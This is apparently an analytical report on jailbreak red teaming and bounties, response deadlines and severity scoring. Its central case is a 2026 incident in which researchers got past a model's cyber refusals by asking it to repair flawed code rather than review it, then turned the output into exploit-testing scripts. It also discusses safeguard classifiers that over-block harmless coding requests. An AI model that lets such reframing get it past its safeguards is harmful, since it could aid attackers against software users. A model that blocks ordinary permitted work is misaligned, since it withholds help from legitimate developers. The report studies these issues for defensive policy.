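A bounty can also make hoarding jailbreaks less attractive. The more people search, the sooner someone else is likely to find and report the same jailbreak. If a bounty reduced the half-life in the example from 12 months to three, the best waiting time would fall from 13 months to almost nothing. A bounty could have this effect only on methods its participants are likely to find, which is another reason to recruit people who attack in different ways.

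### Which questions to give each, and when

The two methods have different strengths:

| | Red team before release | Bounty after release |
|---|---|---|
| Known effort | Good, because the developer pays for the hours and can log them | Poor, unless participants use separate accounts and report their hours |
| Skill | The developer selects for it | Varies widely, and the developer may not know who tried and failed |
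| Variety | Limited by the size of the team, though the developer can assign attack families | Potentially much greater, especially with a steady supply of newcomers |
| Realism | Often tests a prototype, before people have shared jailbreaks for it | Tests the live product while public jailbreaks circulate |
| Secrecy | Easier to protect, and a leaked jailbreak may not work on any public system | Harder to protect, and each jailbreak works until the developer blocks it |
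| Duration | Usually days to months | As long as the model is in use, though interest may fade |

A bounty is better than a red team for finding out whether the red team missed something and whether its result still holds months later. It is worse for measuring how long a skilled person needs to get past the safeguards, because that requires knowing how many hours each person spent and having records of the people who failed.

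The red team should start first, while the developer can still make large changes. A bounty on an early prototype would use up much of the initial burst of interest on flaws that the developer's own testers could have found. Participants might also have moved on by the time the safeguards were ready.

Once the safeguards are nearly final, an invitation-only bounty like Anthropic's 2024 programme can add variety to the testing before release. If participants use separate accounts and the developer records their hours, the bounty has some of the advantages of a red team, and the developer can fix what participants find before the public can use the model. If one participant needs 20 hours to find a universal jailbreak that the red team missed in 200 hours, the developer should include the 20-hour result in its risk estimate before deciding whether to release the model.

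After release, the developer can invite more people and promote the bounty again whenever it makes a major change to the model or safeguards. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a bounty could provide the continuous testing that their safety case requires if it follows the same procedure as the main evaluation. Few public bounties would meet that standard, because participants would need to work on representative requests and the developer would need to record how long they spent, including when they found nothing.

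The developer should therefore keep some paid experts working after release. They can search when the bounty attracts little interest and attempt attacks that take too long for someone who might earn nothing. They can also measure how much work it takes to reuse a jailbreak that a bounty participant has found, which the participant's report may not show.

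## Responding to jailbreaks found after release

A jailbreak report helps protect people only once the developer acts on it. In the earlier example of a 100-request weapons project, a novice needs 70 days with working safeguards and 20 days without them. Suppose a bounty participant reports a universal jailbreak on the day it appears online, and the developer takes three weeks to block it. A novice who started that day would finish before the block, so the report would not affect that attempt.

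After someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer's staff must confirm that it works, judge how serious it is, build a fix, check that the fix doesn't block too many legitimate requests, and release it. A bug bounty speeds up the discovery but none of these later steps. Anthropic lists its bug bounty and rapid response as separate parts of its safeguards plan.

### Three policies and a deadline

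Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer three policies:

1. Test before release. The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a set limit.
2. Keep testing while the model is in use. Red teamers may spend months on one strategy, and they search for new jailbreaks wherever a novice could find them.
3. Correct problems within one month. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer improves the safeguards. If that doesn't work, it restricts access to the model.

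The third policy requires the developer to show, using a forecast, that the risk would stay below the limit for the next month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and expect developers to respond as quickly as they can. They also recommend drills before release, so that the developer knows it can meet its deadline.

Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to find out whether a month is short enough. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment the safeguards fail for everyone. Each novice keeps the progress made so far and continues at the speed of someone with an unsafeguarded model. A novice halfway through the 70-day project would finish in another 10 days instead of 35. The researchers run the simulation many times and record how the yearly rate of harm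 changes.

In the example, the risk rises after the jailbreak appears and eventually levels off. The risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a one-month deadline for responding is sufficient. But the three months start when the jailbreak appears. If the deadline starts only when the developer learns of the jailbreak, the developer has at most two months to notice it. A jailbreak circulating in a private group could stay hidden for longer.

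The simulation makes three assumptions:

- Without its safeguards, the model behaves exactly like the unsafeguarded version. This overstates the risk if the jailbreak makes answers worse.
- A novice's speed depends only on their progress so far and on the AI system currently available. This understates the risk if novices ask all their questions at once and keep the answers.
- The jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts, or when. This probably understates the risk too, since news of a working jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

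The three-month result also depends on the example's inputs. With the figures from the 100-request project, a month is too long. Someone who starts when the jailbreak appears can finish on day 20, and people who had already started finish sooner. If every novice had the jailbreak from the first day, a month without working safeguards would add about 108 expected deaths to the developer's estimate of 157 for the whole year, taking the total well past the limit of 200. A developer should run the simulation with its own inputs and use the result to set its deadline.

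### Harms that are too fast

No deadline helps if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within hours or a few days, as some cyber attacks can. Clymer and colleagues leave this problem open. An attacker might need only one successful session to find a flaw in widely used software and write code that exploits it, and would still have that code if the developer blocked the jailbreak the next day. For these harms, a developer has to rely on safeguards that work before or during the session, such as identity checks and classifiers.

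Society can also reduce the damage from attacks that succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. But defenders then need a model that can find software flaws, and attackers want one too. This conflict was central to a dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two models on 9 June, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for only a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only the most skilled human experts are better than Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws. The safety of the public release therefore depended on Fable 5's safeguards.

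In the month before the release, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also gave the classifiers an unusually large "safety margin", meaning they block many requests that are probably harmless to miss fewer harmful ones.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that thousands of hours of red teaming by the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff found no universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's model card as saying that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. But the absence of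 a universal jailbreak did not mean that experts found the model hard to jailbreak in other ways.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the cyber safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read their paper after Anthropic sent her a copy. Her *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* reports that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. In several manual steps, the researchers turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic says the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one.

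Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have discussed the issue with US officials, though his concerns were about advanced models in general.

On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. CNAS describes the directive as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

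### The dispute over how serious it was

Anthropic says the government's letter did not explain the specific security concern. CNAS reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The administration described the source of the jailbreak report as a "highly credible trusted partner".

The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, relaying reporting by Axios, says officials also accused Anthropic of ignoring a recent executive order on cybersecurity. The order called for voluntary government oversight, and Anthropic released Fable 5 before the government had set up the body that could have approved the model. One official also said Anthropic had known that a jailbreak could occur. But a jailbreak could occur in any public model, so this cannot explain why the government restricted Fable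 5. The complaint about a slow response is more relevant, because a delay would have been dangerous if the jailbreak had given attackers new abilities.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company argued that if such a finding justified withdrawing a model, developers could hardly release any new models. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

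Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Most of the outside experts who commented publicly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris argued that defenders need a model that can find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and that removing this ability would make the model worse for defence. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

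This support is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, and wrote that colleagues who shared her view had not yet seen it. She had received it from Anthropic and had signed the letter, so her review was well informed but not neutral.

The paper's design also limits what anyone can conclude from it. Using known and planted flaws lets the researchers check the answers, but weaker models may find those flaws too. The weaker models' success shows that these results gave an attacker little help, but not whether the same method would have made Fable 5 reveal flaws that only a stronger model could find. Anthropic says the method exposed no such capability. A developer could check this by testing the jailbroken model and its less restricted version on harder, unpublished flaws. If both found about the same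 number, the jailbreak would be serious.

The exploit demonstration is harder to classify than the repairs. Anthropic considers the finding routine defensive work that its safeguards blocked only out of caution. But it also lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. A script that tests a repair may also show how to attack an unrepaired system, so the same code could count as either routine defensive work or exploit development.

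### The fix and its cost

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

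CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. An outside test is better evidence than Anthropic's own word, but this account of the test comes from Anthropic.

The block rate applies only to the method in the report. Even with that method, if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A developer can ask red teamers to look for variants to test whether a fix covers more than the reported prompt.

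The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about excessive blocking at the model's first release. Moussouris later criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders and waste computing power.

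If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work, the fix prevented little harm and made the model less useful to programmers. Its main benefit may have been to get the model back online. If the government was right, the extra false alarms were acceptable. Outsiders cannot judge whether the fix was worthwhile because they have no figure for the false alarms and no agreed measure of the jailbreak's severity.

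The episode took 18 days from the directive to the lifting of controls. This would have met a one-month deadline, but only because Anthropic had cut off all its users in the meantime. CNAS lists several milder responses, including patching the jailbreak, making broader changes to the safeguards and limiting access to people with verified identities. Anthropic could not limit access this way because it could not quickly verify nationality. A developer that wants to restrict access without shutting a model down needs to build the necessary controls before release.

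### A scale for severity

In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it had been working with its Glasswing partners. The aim is to help developers decide which reports need attention first, and to let companies and governments describe a jailbreak's danger in the same terms. The scale has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
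|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work and skill with AI an attacker needs to turn the known method into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
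| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

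Reviewers may use their judgement to raise the level but not to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous result, if the developer cannot fix it soon, or if an attacker could combine it with another known jailbreak.

Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak makes a present-day model find this flaw. Every security scanner already detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. If a jailbreak had made a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have received a higher level. Even if the method worked on nothing else, and so scored zero for breadth, reviewers could have raised the level because the flaw was new, hard to find and present in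 so much software.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a jailbreak that produces a harmless database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

The rule against lowering a level makes it harder for a developer to play down a bad result at the end of the process, but the developer can still influence the result through the individual scores, especially capability gain. According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding, weaker models could do everything in the report, which would make the capability gain zero and the finding CJS-0. Someone who believed the method would also work on harder flaws would score the finding much higher. An independent body should therefore check the capability gain whenever a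 developer scores a jailbreak of its own model.

Another drawback of measuring against existing tools is that the same jailbreak of Fable 5 will receive a lower score as other companies release more capable models, even if it would help an attacker just as much as before. The lower score makes sense when one company is deciding whether to fix one jailbreak, because a fix achieves little if attackers can switch to another model. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody fixes a weakness that they all share.

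Adding the scores can also give odd results. A public, easy and broad jailbreak with a small capability gain could outscore a secret one that would greatly help an expert. Reviewers could raise the second jailbreak's score but not lower the first's.

CNAS proposes a different set of axes. Like Anthropic, it considers how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are and how easily people can obtain the jailbreak. It also considers whether the jailbreak works only in single exchanges or throughout a long agentic task. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for this, which could matter a great deal in a multi-step cyber attack. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on models from several companies and assess their severity. This would reduce the developer's influence over the score, but the agencies would need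 enough staff to respond quickly.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another score, from 0 to 10, for jailbreaks submitted to its bounty. The score rises with the number of models and vendors affected, the range of subjects and the danger of the answers. Jailbreaks that work on many vendors' models therefore score higher, which partly addresses the problem with Anthropic's moving baseline.

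A severity score is useful only if it changes what the developer does. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels at all hours. It has not announced a deadline for confirming severity, so a slow assessment could delay the response. A developer could set a time limit for the assessment and another for the fix at each severity level, using simulations like the one by Clymer and colleagues to choose these limits.

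### Testing only for universal jailbreaks

Before release, Anthropic's red teaming focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, and its standing bounty pays for them. Yet a narrow jailbreak, the Amazon method, led to Fable 5's withdrawal three days after release. Finding no universal jailbreak was therefore not enough to settle whether the model should stay available. The testers did not necessarily miss a dangerous weakness, though, because the Amazon method may have been harmless.

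The focus on universal jailbreaks suits long weapons projects better than cyber attacks, which can require much less help from the model. A jailbreak that works for only one kind of request could be very dangerous if it gets the model to find a new flaw in software that millions of people run. Anthropic's rule for raising a CJS level allows for this case, so Anthropic should also test for it before release.

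A bounty that paid for every narrow jailbreak would attract many trivial reports, leaving staff less time for the serious ones. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests, and anyone who gets one of these through has technically found a jailbreak. A developer could instead pay according to capability gain and set a minimum score for any reward. Participants would then have a reason to show what their method adds to existing tools, rather than only that it gets past a refusal.

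In July, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, including ones that are not universal. In *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on El lado del mal, the security researcher Chema Alonso welcomes the change and contrasts it with OpenAI's public bounty, which still excludes jailbreaks. He also thinks Anthropic's severity scale will show a jailbreak's real effect more clearly than the usual tests, which only count how many forbidden prompts get an answer.

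The same scale could improve how developers report red-team results before release. Alongside the hours its testers spent looking for universal jailbreaks, a developer could publish how many narrow ones they found at each severity level and how many it had fixed. Governments and customers would then know what kinds of jailbreak to expect, and a later report would be alarming only if it described a jailbreak more severe than those already disclosed.
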